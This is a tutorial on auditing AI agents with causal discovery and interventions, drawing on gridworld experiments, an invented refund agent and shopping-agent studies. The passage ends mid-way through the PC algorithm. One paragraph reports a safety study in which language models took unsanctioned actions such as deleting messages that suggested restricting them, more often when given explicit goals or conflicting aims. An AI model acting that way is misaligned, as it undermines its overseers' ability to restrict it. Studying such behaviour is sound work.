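# Using causal discovery to find which variables an agent's decisions depend on

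## What it means for an agent's decision to depend on a variable

Causal discovery infers cause and effect from data. Its methods take records of several variables, or the results of experiments on them, and return a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces causal modelling to the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists now use such models to study, for example, what influences earnings or health.

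The same methods apply to an artificial agent, meaning a program that receives observations and chooses actions. An auditor who has a trained agent, records of its behaviour and some freedom to experiment on it may want to know which variables its decisions depend on. For example, a bank would want to know whether its loan program responds to an applicant's income or postcode. Before using any algorithm, the auditor has to decide what "depend" means, because the word has several meanings that can give different answers for the same agent.

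### Two agents that look alike in the logs

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (DeepMind, 2021) shows the difficulty with a small experiment on two agents in a gridworld, a simulated space made of squares. A reward lies to the left or right, and the floor is either grass or sand. In ordinary runs, the floor type is correlated with the reward's side. When the reward was on the left, both agents went left with an estimated probability of 0.996, based on 1,000 runs. When it was on the right, one agent went right with probability 0.987 and the other with probability 0.996. Anyone who had only these figures would conclude that both agents go where the reward is.

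The researchers then placed the reward without regard to the floor. One agent still went to it with probability 0.996. The other went left with probability 0.536 when they put the reward on the left and 0.527 when they put it on the right. That difference of 0.009 is less than the sampling error one would expect from 1,000 runs, so this agent was following the floor, not the reward.

An agent that goes by the floor can hardly reach the reward 98.7% of the time unless the floor and the reward agree in nearly every run. The logs therefore held few or no runs in which going by the floor and going by the reward would send the agent in different directions. If the two always agree, even a million more runs of the same kind would make the 0.996 more precise but would not show which rule the agent follows.

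*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives a similar case. Suppose a delivery robot has only ever met blue crates. A program that learns from observation alone might conclude that the robot can deliver a crate only if it is blue. Nothing in the robot's history would contradict this, so someone has to give the robot a red crate to test it.

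Researchers now run this kind of test on language models at a much larger scale. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, studies what leads models to take "unsanctioned" actions, such as deleting messages that suggest restricting the model. The researchers chose 12 features of the situation, such as whether humans were monitoring the model. They built 11 test environments in which they could switch each feature on or off independently, and ran 23 models more than 600,000 times. Because they switched the features at random, they would not mistake the effect of one feature for that of another that usually occurs with it. Two features, giving the model explicit goals and implying that the humans' aims differed from the model's, each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5.

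### An agent that grants refunds

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to decide refund claims. For each claim, the agent receives a field that records whether the goods arrived damaged and a customer message whose tone is either angry or calm. Half the claims concern damaged goods. Customers write angrily in 90% of the claims with damaged goods and in 10% of the others. The agent grants a refund with probability 0.95 if the tone is angry and 0.05 if it is calm, regardless of what the damage field contains.

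An agent's decision about a refund could plausibly depend on something other than the merits of the claim. *DRIP-R* (2026) is a benchmark that tests language-model agents on retail cases where the shop's policy is ambiguous. In each of the four models tested, the agent's assigned persona affected how often it denied a request.

To someone reading the shop's records, the invented agent appears to refund damaged goods. Averaging over the two tones gives

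P(refund | damage) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

P(refund | no damage) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

The same numbers, laid out as the refunds one would expect from 2,000 claims:

| Goods | Tone | Claims | Refunds | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Angry | 900 | 855 | 0.95 |
| Damaged | Calm | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Undamaged | Angry | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
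| Undamaged | Calm | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |

The agent's *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which it turns what it observes and remembers into an action. Here the policy is the pair of probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. The policy is one part of a larger *structural causal model*, a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and of random noise. The refund model has three equations. A coin flip determines damage, damage and some noise determine tone, and tone and some more noise determine the refund. The *causal graph* is the drawing of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

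damage → tone → refund

A direct cause in the graph is a *parent* of its effect. Damage is a parent of tone, and tone is the only parent of the refund.

*Logs* are data recorded while nobody interfered. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, the auditor replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This is different from observing that X has the value x. Among customers who write angrily, 90% have damaged goods (900 of 1,000 in the table). If the auditor rewrites every message to be angry, every customer then has an angry message, and only 50% of them have damaged goods, because rewriting a message doesn't affect the goods.

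### Association, total effect and direct dependence

In one sense, the agent's decision depends on damage because the two are associated in the logs, where the refund rate is 0.86 with damage and 0.14 without. This *association* is enough for forecasting. If the shop's accountant knows how many damaged parcels went out last week, they can use it to predict the refund bill, as long as the customers and the agent stay the same.

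In a second sense, dependence is the *total effect* of a variable, which is how much the action changes when someone sets that variable and everything downstream of it is free to respond. Suppose a warehouse worker flips a coin for each parcel and drops the parcel on heads. Most customers who get a broken article are angry, and the agent responds to their anger, so 86% of customers with broken articles receive refunds, against 14% of the others. The total effect of damage is therefore 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. Multiplying the effects along the arrows gives the same result, since damage raises the chance of an angry message by 0.8, an angry message raises the chance of a refund by 0.9, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The total effect can be used to predict consequences in the world, such as how far the refund bill would fall if the shop bought better packaging.

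In this example the total effect equals the association, because nothing influences both damage and refunds. The two differed greatly for the gridworld agent that followed the floor. In the logs, it went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left and 0.013 when it was on the right, a difference of 0.983, but the total effect of the reward's position was about 0.009.

Suppose the auditor takes a stored claim, changes the damage field from "yes" to "no", leaves the customer's message unchanged, and submits the claim again. The chance of a refund stays at 0.95 if the message was angry and at 0.05 if it was calm. In this third sense, the decision does not depend on damage. An action has a *direct dependence* on a variable if changing that variable changes the action's distribution for at least one fixed setting of all the other inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy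 explains the arrows of a causal graph in the same way, and Verma and Srivastava's work on agents uses an equivalent definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The definition is based on the action's distribution because many agents act partly at random, so a single changed outcome would prove little.

Direct dependence is the relevant sense if the auditor wants to know what rule the agent follows. The association and the total effect also depend on the agent's surroundings. Suppose customers learn that angry messages get refunds, and they all start to write angrily. The agent then grants 95% of claims, whether or not the article is damaged. The association between damage and refunds falls from 0.72 to zero, and the total effect of damage also falls to zero, although the agent hasn't changed. Its decisions still depend directly on tone and not on damage. An auditor who already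 knew this could have predicted the change, and could also have warned the shop that a calm customer with a broken article has a 5% chance of a refund.

The total effect still matters in an audit. If the variables were a customer's ethnicity and dialect instead of damage and tone, an agent with no direct dependence on ethnicity could still treat two groups very differently because of dialect. A regulator would rightly want to know the total effect, but the agent's developers could not tell from it alone which input to repair. It seems best to treat the direct and total effects as answers to separate questions and to say which effect a given test measures.

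The definition requires a change in only "at least one fixed setting" of the other inputs, so an auditor can miss a dependence by testing the wrong settings. Suppose a variant of the refund agent pays every angry customer and looks at the damage field only when the message is calm. An auditor who edits the damage field only on angry claims will see no change, however many claims they try, even though the agent's decision depends on that field. One setting in which the action's distribution changes is enough to establish a dependence, but ruling one out requires, in principle, checking every setting of the other inputs. With seven yes-or-no inputs, that means 2⁶ = 64 settings for each input. Averaging can also hide a dependence. If a feature makes an action more likely in half of the situations and less likely in the other half, its average effect can be zero, and a study that reports only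 the average would miss it.

Whether a dependence is direct also depends on which variables are listed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly states. If the auditor added a variable for some internal score that the agent computes from the message, and the agent's decision used only that score, the arrow from tone would go to the score and tone would no longer be a parent of the refund, even though the agent had not changed. The parents of an action also don't reveal what the agent is trying to achieve, because a trained policy is generally frozen and does not adapt when its actions begin to have different consequences, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note in *Discovering Agents*.

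### From independences to graphs

Two assumptions about independence let us use logs as evidence about which arrows exist, even though nobody set any of the variables in them. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not help predict the other.

The *Markov condition* holds that each variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given its parents. In the refund example, damage carries no further information about the refund once the tone is known. The table shows a refund rate of 0.95 for angry messages and 0.05 for calm ones in both rows. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that the condition follows once one accepts that a structural causal model with independent noise terms describes the chosen variables, so the substantive assumption is the model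 itself.

*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data follows from the graph, so no real dependence is masked. It is easier to violate. Huber (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery*, imagines a training programme that raises earnings but mostly enrols people whose background lowers them. If the two influences cancel exactly, training and earnings are independent in the data, and an algorithm that relies on faithfulness will wrongly delete the arrow from training to earnings.

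Such exact cancellation is rare in linear models, in the sense that the parameter values that violate faithfulness provably form a set of measure zero, roughly a vanishing fraction of all possible values. But Kugler and colleagues note that violations arise naturally in systems with mechanistic relationships, and they regard the assumption as untestable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some violations can be detected, because they produce a pattern of independences that no graph could produce faithfully. The two positions are compatible, because other violations can't be detected this way. In Huber's example, the data fit a simpler but wrong graph perfectly well.

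Even when both assumptions hold, logs usually fit more than one graph. The *equivalence class* is the set of graphs that the available data cannot tell apart. In the refund logs all three pairs of variables are associated, and the only independence is that between damage and refund given tone. Three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

damage → tone → refund

damage ← tone ← refund

damage ← tone → refund

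No amount of log data can distinguish the three graphs without further assumptions. We can rule out the second because a refund that the agent has not yet granted cannot have made the customer angry. The third would be the right graph if a clerk filled in the damage field and ticked "damaged" whenever an angry customer needed placating. The total effect of damage on refunds is 0.72 in the first graph and zero in the third, but in both graphs the refund depends directly only on tone, its one parent.

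### Why the auditor's problem is easier than the general one

General causal discovery tries to work out every arrow among a set of variables, and the number of candidate graphs grows very fast as variables are added. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) gives the count as 25 for three variables and 783,702,329,343 for eight. An auditor who wants only the parents of one action has far fewer possibilities to consider. The inputs come before the action, so any arrow between an input and the action must point towards the action. The auditor doesn't need to know the arrows among the inputs. With eight variables, seven inputs and one action, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of parents. For the refund agent there are four: neither input, damage alone, tone alone, or both.

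Time order also removes much of the need for faithfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which shows that the probabilities alone determine the whole graph if only earlier variables can cause later ones, every combination of values has positive probability, no common cause is missing from the list of variables, and the probabilities satisfy the Markov condition and minimality. Minimality is weaker than faithfulness and requires only that each arrow make some difference given the variable's other parents. The proof also provides a method, which is to start with the probability of the action given all the earlier variables and remove those that make no difference.

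In the refund agent's table, damaged and undamaged goods have the same value when tone is held fixed, 0.95 if the tone is angry and 0.05 if it is calm, so the decision does not depend on damage. It does depend on tone, because changing the tone from angry to calm lowers the value from 0.95 to 0.05 whether or not the goods are damaged. The logs alone are enough to get the right answer here, and Huber's offsetting influences could not have distorted it, because each comparison holds the other input fixed.

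*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* takes the stricter position that observation alone could not answer any of the six questions about agents it examines. This is easy to accept for the grass and sand agents, and Pearl's second condition explains why. In the refund logs, tone and damage disagree in 200 of 2,000 claims, and the whole inference depends on those 200. If tone agreed with damage 99.9% of the time, we would expect only one calm customer with damaged goods among 2,000 claims, and the theorem would still be true but of little use. At 100%, it would no longer apply. This problem tends to be acute for trained agents, because an agent has no reason to learn to distinguish between two inputs that always occur together in training. An auditor who can submit claims to the agent can solve it by creating the missing combinations, such as calm customers with damaged goods, in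 as many claims as the budget allows.

Huber, who writes for economists, also treats finding the direct causes of a single outcome as a more modest and more feasible aim than learning a full graph. This requires an assumption that he calls strong, that the data include every variable that influences both a candidate cause and the outcome. An economist who studies earnings can seldom be confident of this. The auditor of an agent has better grounds for assuming it, because nothing can influence the action except through what reaches the policy, namely the agent's observations, its memory and any random numbers it draws. A hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences both an input and the action, can therefore distort the analysis only through something that the agent received and the auditor left out of the data.

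When an agent acts more than once, one decision can affect the variables that influence the next. For example, a customer may write back angrily after the refund agent turns down a first request, and that anger may influence the agent's next decision. A graph with a single node for tone and a single node for the decision would need arrows in both directions. The usual solution is to give each variable a time index, so that the tone of the second message is a different variable from the tone of the first. Every arrow then runs forward in time, and the auditor can look for the parents of each decision separately, with the agent's earlier decisions among the candidates.

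## Choosing the variables and running the interventions

An auditor needs a list of candidate variables before testing which ones are parents of an action, and no test can detect a cause that is missing from the list. The list for the invented refund agent had only two variables, damage and tone. A real agent receives a whole web page or a long text, which the auditor has to decide how to divide into variables.

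### What belongs on the list

The auditor must be able to set each variable separately. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* describes this requirement as logical independence, meaning that no variable's value follows by definition from the values of the others.

Suppose the auditor of the refund agent adds a third variable, mismatch, because a mismatch between tone and damage could be a sign of fraud. It is "yes" when an angry message comes with undamaged goods or a calm one with damaged goods. Any two of the three variables now determine the third, so only four of the eight combinations can exist, and nobody can change the tone while holding both damage and mismatch fixed. A test that varies one input at a time then has nothing to compare, and it will report no parents even for an agent that responds strongly to tone. The logs also become ambiguous, because tone alone predicts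 the refund rate and so do damage and mismatch together. The auditor should drop mismatch. If the agent does react to mismatches, the effect of tone will differ between damaged and undamaged goods.

Variables that cannot be changed independently can sometimes be redefined so that they can. For example, a shop's page may show a list price, a discount and a final price, where the final price is the list price minus the discount. If the variables are defined as the text on the page, the auditor can change each one separately, even if the displayed final price no longer matches the other two numbers. Defining variables as what the agent receives is usually better, although an edit that makes the page contradict itself may change more than the auditor intended.

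The layout of a test can also make two variables change together. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, points out that on a labelled shelf the order of the labels always matches the order of positions in the image. If the labels run A, B, C from left to right, the test can't distinguish a model that tends to pick "A" from one that tends to pick the leftmost product. Shuffling the labels makes it possible to tell these two tendencies apart.

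The variables also have to be fine enough to tell rival explanations apart. For example, a refund agent might respond to threats of a bad review, granting 95% of claims with a threat and 5% of the rest. If half the angry messages contain a threat and no calm message does, an auditor who records only tone will find refund rates of 50% for angry messages and 5% for calm ones. The decision does vary with tone as the auditor has defined it, but filtering out insults would not change the refunds. Splitting tone into "insulting" and "threatening" would show that only threats affect the decision. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, though, so there is a case for splitting only where the auditor takes both explanations seriously.

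The variables should also include the agent's memory. In another gridworld from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, the agent passes a grass or sand tile that marks the side of the reward, then has to turn the correct way at the end of a corridor, where it can no longer see the tile. Two agents, one with an internal memory and one without, both reached the correct end in at least 97% of ordinary runs. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall midway. The agent with a memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without one did so with probability 0.107 after a grass tile and 0.004 after sand, because it had been keeping track of the tile by walking along one wall. An auditor who listed only what the agent can see at the junction would correctly explain the choice of the agent without a memory. The other agent's choice would look random,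 since it turns left in some runs and right in others with the same view.

Most of a language-model agent's memory is text that the auditor can read and edit. It consists of earlier messages, the agent's notes and the outputs of tools, which are programs the agent calls, such as an order database. Tool outputs are easy to forget because no customer wrote them. If a look-up returns "two earlier complaints", that line can affect the refund and, through the agent's replies, the customer's tone. If the auditor leaves it off the list of variables, it becomes a hidden common cause of both.

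### The leave-one-out test

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that follows directly from the definition of direct dependence. Their version looks for every arrow among a set of variables. For the parents of a single action it reduces to this:

```
parents = empty set
for each input W:
    for each setting y of all the other inputs:
        for each pair of values w, w' of W:
            if P(action | do(others = y, W = w))
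               differs from P(action | do(others = y, W = w')):
                add W to parents
                go on to the next input
return parents
```

The procedure checks the definition case by case, so Kenton and colleagues' proof that it returns the correct graph takes one line. The proof doesn't require faithfulness and holds even if the graph contains cycles, but it assumes that the auditor can set every input and knows the resulting probabilities exactly.

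The number of settings to test doubles with each added yes-or-no input. Ten inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and twenty have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If the agent acts partly at random, the auditor has to run each setting repeatedly. A hundred runs per setting would mean about 100,000 runs for ten inputs and about 105 million for twenty.

Even with 100 runs per setting, the difference between two estimated probabilities near one half has a standard error of about 0.07. With ten inputs there are 10 × 512 = 5,120 comparisons, so an auditor who used the usual 5% significance level would expect about 256 false alarms from an agent that ignored all ten. At a level strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely (0.05 divided by 5,120), the auditor would have only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3. The refund agent's difference of 0.9 would be easy to detect, but a real agent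 may have weaker dependences.

Kenton and colleagues say that standard discovery algorithms could replace the test, which they do not recommend for its efficiency. They add that faster algorithms usually require more assumptions. Later sections describe several such algorithms, along with less demanding experimental designs.

### Whether the auditor needs a discovery algorithm at all

An auditor who can submit any input to the agent could simply randomise. They could set each of twenty inputs by a coin flip, run the agent 2,000 times, and use the same runs to compare the agent's decisions with each input on and off. Each input would be on in about 1,000 runs, and the standard error of each difference would be at most about 0.022. No hidden common cause could distort the comparison, because only the coin determines the input. For the refund agent, the average effect of tone would be near 0.9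 and that of damage near zero.

Such tests are easier to run on language models than on people. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), which uses models to stand in for customers, notes that a model with no memory between calls can respond to both versions of the same case any number of times. A person would remember the first version when seeing the second.

I think this objection is largely right for a single decision when runs take little compute and the auditor can set the inputs. In that case, a randomised test needs fewer assumptions than any discovery algorithm and is easier to explain. But it estimates averages, so it lacks the leave-one-out test's guarantee about every setting.

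Discovery becomes worthwhile when one of those conditions fails. If a single run is a day-long programming task or a robot trial, 2,000 runs may be impractical, and the auditor can first use existing logs to rule out many candidates. Access may also be limited. An investigator looking into a bank's past decisions may have the records but not the loan program, and even a cooperative developer may not let outsiders edit the agent's memory. The auditor may also need to know how the inputs affect each other. Randomising damage and tone separately breaks the causal link between them, so the shop can't use the experiment to estimate how much better packaging would save on refunds.

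### Randomising a page of eight products

Researchers now often run randomised tests on shopping agents, because a product page is already divided into fields. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 scenarios for each product category. In each one, they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags.

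They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard formula for choices among several options. It gives product j a score

U(j) = position terms + tag terms + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ (rating) + b₃ ln(number of reviews) + a constant for the product

and the probability that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / [exp(U(1)) + … + exp(U(8))].

The estimated coefficients for three models from 2025 were as follows. The position terms are relative to the bottom row and the rightmost column.

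| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Sponsored | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Overall Pick | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Only X Remaining | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
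| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

Each coefficient describes a change in a product's odds of being chosen. If Claude Sonnet 4 chooses a product 10% of the time, an Overall Pick tag multiplies its odds by e^1.060 ≈ 2.89, which raises the probability to 0.289 / (0.289 + 0.9) ≈ 24%. Doubling the price instead multiplies the odds by 2^−1.623 ≈ 0.32 and lowers the probability to about 3.5%. Dividing another coefficient by the size of the price coefficient makes it possible to calculate the price increase that would cancel an advantage. A seller whose product moves from the bottom row to the top could charge e^(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.1 times the original price and still be chosen as often by Claude Sonnet 4, but only about 1.17 times the original price with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

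All three models chose cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products more often. Their column preferences differed greatly. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Order still affected choices when the products were sent as a plain text list with no page layout. Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce its effect.

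ACES randomises the fields, so these coefficients measure causal effects. In a real shop, a "Sponsored" tag comes with a prominent position, so the shop's records would mix their effects. ACES varies the tag and the position separately, and the tag by itself slightly lowers the chance of a sale.

The regression loses detail about when each input matters. The formula has one price coefficient, so it assumes that doubling the price cuts a product's odds by the same factor whether its rating is the best on the page or the worst. An agent that always took the highest-rated product, and looked at price only to break ties, would violate that assumption. The fitted model would still have moderate coefficients for both rating and price, and the table would not show that price was irrelevant on most pages.

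### Price matters more when ratings are equal

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, a program that intercepts web pages and edits them before the agent sees them. In the experiment, the agent has two similar products open in separate tabs and must put one in the cart. The researchers combined 50 product pairs with ten short persuasive texts, such as "This product is a best seller!", and attached each text to the first product, the second or neither, which gave 1,500 configurations. They ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models and further variants.

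They ran the experiment with ordinary pairs, with pairs that had equal ratings, and with equal ratings and prices. The change in the probability of choosing the cheaper product, in percentage points, was:

| | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4 | 61.7 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | −9.0 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 83.3 | −11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 | 93.2 | −4.6 |

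In the last column, "cheaper" means the product that was cheaper before the researchers edited its price. None of the four figures there differs significantly from zero, which suggests that the models responded to the displayed price and not to something else about cheap products. The rise from the first column to the second fits a rule of looking at ratings first and price second. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to select new pairs to get equal ratings, but the rise is very large.

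On ordinary pairs, rating had an effect of 77.6 points on o3's choices, far more than price did. An auditor who tested only those pairs would have missed how strongly price affects the choice when ratings are equal. Adding a persuasive text to a product also had a larger effect on equal pairs, where it made o3 choose that product 48.4 points more often, compared with 7.7 on ordinary pairs. When thirty people were given the same choices on ordinary pairs, order, rating, price and the texts had effects of between 4 and 10 points.

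ABxLab also gives a real example of why variables should be finely divided. Two of the ten texts appealed to authority. One said leading experts recommended the product, and the other said it was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The Wirecutter text had the largest effect of all ten in every version of the experiment, so a single variable called "authority" would have combined two quite different effects. The user's instructions were an equally important input. When the researchers added a sentence saying the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of such recommendations almost disappeared.

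Averaging can be most misleading for position. A careful experimenter shows each pair of products in both orders and pools the results, so that position cannot distort the estimate for price. But if an agent always takes the first product, each product is chosen in one order and not the other, so its pooled share is one half, the same as if the agent had chosen at random. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) warns against reading such a share as indifference. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* therefore first measures how often a model chooses the first option, and treats the model as stuck on position if this fraction is below 15% or above 85%. Five small models failed this check so badly that further analysis of their choices was pointless.

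### Whether the results hold for newer models

The finding that agents respond to order has held up in 2026, but the size and direction of the effect have varied. Besbes and colleagues have since run ACES on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again found position effects that differed between models. According to *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, an account of the study on the marketing site Agile Brand Guide, GPT-5.1 least favoured the position that GPT-4.1 had most favoured. A shop that had arranged its page for GPT-4.1 would have had to rearrange it for GPT-5.1.

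The same model can also behave differently under different settings. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and varied how much reasoning each did before acting. Position affected the final choice mainly at lower levels of reasoning effort. An auditor should therefore test the agent with the settings its users will have, and include reasoning effort as a variable if users can change it.

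*A Cue's Hidden Price* shows that a strong dependence can matter very little. When prices were equal, every model tested chose the first-listed product almost every time, so a leave-one-out test on equally priced products would show a near-total dependence on position. Yet for the price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a discount slightly above that on the other product cancelled it. For two models that largely ignored price, being listed first was worth more than 80%.

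Some position effects have failed to replicate. *CITECHOICE* (2026) swapped the ranks of documents in a search agent's results and recorded which ones the agent cited. In an exploratory round, moving a document up four places appeared to raise its chance of citation by 30 percentage points, but that estimate came from only 10 pairs, with an interval from 0 to 60. In a fresh set of 56 pairs, the effect of a four-place move was zero, and the effects of shorter moves ranged from −6.7 to +9.1 points. Testing many inputs and distances will produce some large effects by chance, so it's worth holding back some cases to check them.

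### How far to move a variable

Besbes and colleagues chose price changes large enough to affect the agent's choice but small enough to leave the set of products recognisable. Their coefficients hold for changes of about that size. Every intervention covers a limited range of changes, and the choice of range can determine which variables the agent's decisions appear to depend on.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* has a clear example in a square room where an agent has to pick up a reward. The researchers trained one agent with rewards anywhere in the room and another with rewards only in the southern quadrant. They then placed the reward in each quadrant in turn and recorded how often each agent collected it:

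| Reward placed in | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

If an auditor moved the reward only within the southern quadrant, even thousands of times, the two agents would appear equally good, and their success would not appear to depend on where the reward was. Moving the reward north reveals the difference between them. If the auditor used the whole room but reported only an average, the second agent's success rate would be about 0.61, which hides both its near-perfect record in the south and its failure in the north.

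In the leave-one-out pseudocode, "each pair of values" means each pair within the range the auditor chooses to test. A finding of no dependence covers only the values tried, so it is sensible to test the range the agent may meet in use, which is often wider than the range in its logs. The researchers suggest dividing the room more finely where performance drops, and an auditor could do the same with prices or the length of a customer's message.

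### Replaying an agent that takes many steps

A shopping choice or a refund decision may be the last of many steps. For example, an agent may read a message, look up an order, reason about it, call a refund tool and write a reply. If the outcome is bad, the auditor has to find the responsible step before asking what that step depended on. Reading the transcript is an unreliable way to find it. On *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, language models that read the transcripts identified the responsible step about 14% of the time at best.

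Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses interventions instead. The program saves everything the agent had in front of it at each step, including its instructions, tool descriptions and message history. An auditor can return to any saved state, change something and let the agent continue from there. Shah defines five changes:

- resample the step, by having the same model choose again from the same state
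- force a particular action
- replace what a tool returned
- edit the message history
- switch to a different model from that step onwards

The gridworld researchers could rewind and branch their simulations exactly because they controlled the random seed. This is often impossible with a commercial language model. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, the provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action, and repeats each intervention many times to estimate the distribution of outcomes. A model running on the auditor's own machine, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replayed exactly.

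Resampling a step also means resampling the steps after it, so a step with no influence can appear to have as large an effect as the decision itself. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, decides whether to give a refund, and then writes to the customer. In this case it has refunded a calm customer with undamaged goods, which it does in 5% of such cases. Resampling the letter never changes the refund. Resampling the decision reduces the refund rate from 100% to 5%. Resampling the look-up also reduces it to 5%, even if the look-up had no influence on anything, because the agent then has to decide again.

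Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. In this example that is the decision, since resampling the letter has no effect. The rule is sensible, but which step it selects depends on the number of replays. If the agent cancelled the refund while writing the letter in 1% of runs, the rule would select the decision after a few dozen replays and the letter after several thousand.

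Resampling can also miss a dependence, which is a bigger problem for an auditor looking for dependences. If the customer had been angry, the agent would grant the refund 95% of the time. Resampling the decision would then lower the refund rate only from 1 to 0.95, and 20 replays would have a 36% chance of all ending in a refund. Resampling measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step, so it would reveal almost nothing here, even though the agent's rule is as bad as the shop fears. To find the cause, the auditor has to edit the message, and a calm version lowers the refund rate to 0.05.

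Some failures need two steps to go wrong together. Shah handles these with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages the difference each step makes over every order in which one could fix the steps at what actually happened. In a synthetic test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The total effect to be divided was 0.91, which implies that each step went wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled. The values are easy to work out by hand. With neither step fixed, the outcome is bad with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With one fixed at its bad action the probability is 0.3, and with both fixed it is 1. Each step therefore contributes

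½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The program estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and close to zero for a third that didn't, with a total of 0.909. Resampling the steps one at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which add up to far more than the total. In a separate test with three steps, where only the middle one was decisive, the latest-step rule identified it.

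These checks show that the arithmetic works when the model of the agent is correct and has three steps, but they don't test how well the program finds a cause that no one planted in a long run by a real agent. The demonstrations also used simulated tools. If an auditor replayed a real refund agent with its tools connected, each replay could issue another refund.

Once replay has located the step, the auditor no longer needs to run the agent to the end. They can edit one item in the saved state, such as the customer's message or the result of the look-up, hold the rest fixed, and sample only the agent's next action many times. Because no later steps are run, any difference in the action's distribution shows that the action depends directly on the edited item. This is the leave-one-out test again, applied to a state that may contain hundreds of items.

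## Finding the action's causes with independence and invariance tests

An auditor who can't run an agent often enough for a leave-one-out test may still have logs of thousands of its past decisions. *Constraint-based discovery* builds a causal graph from these logs by testing which variables are independent given which others. The same tests work on experimental data, so even a few experiments can add to what the auditor learns from the logs.

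### Testing for independence

For yes-or-no variables, a common choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. It compares the number of claims in each cell of a table with the number we would expect if the two variables were unrelated:

χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

Of the shop's 2,000 claims, 1,000 led to refunds, and 860 of those refunds went to customers with damaged goods. If damage and refunds were unrelated, we would expect 500. The other three cells of the damage-by-refund table also differ from 500 by 360, so χ² = 4 × 360² / 500 = 1,036.8. If damage and refunds were unrelated, χ² would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of samples, so they are clearly dependent.

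To test for independence given tone, the auditor calculates the sum separately for angry and calm messages and adds the two results. The agent refunded 950 of the 1,000 angry claims, or 95%. Of those 1,000 claims, 900 concerned damaged goods, so under independence we would expect 900 × 0.95 = 855 refunds for damaged goods, which matches the table. The calm claims match too, so χ² is zero. Counts in real logs would vary randomly around these values, and the auditor would treat any χ² below 5.99, the 5% threshold for two groups, as consistent with independence.

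### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991, turns a series of such tests into a graph. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe it in detail. In outline:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each connected pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one other variable held fixed, then two, and so on. If a test finds independence, delete the edge and note which variables were fixed.
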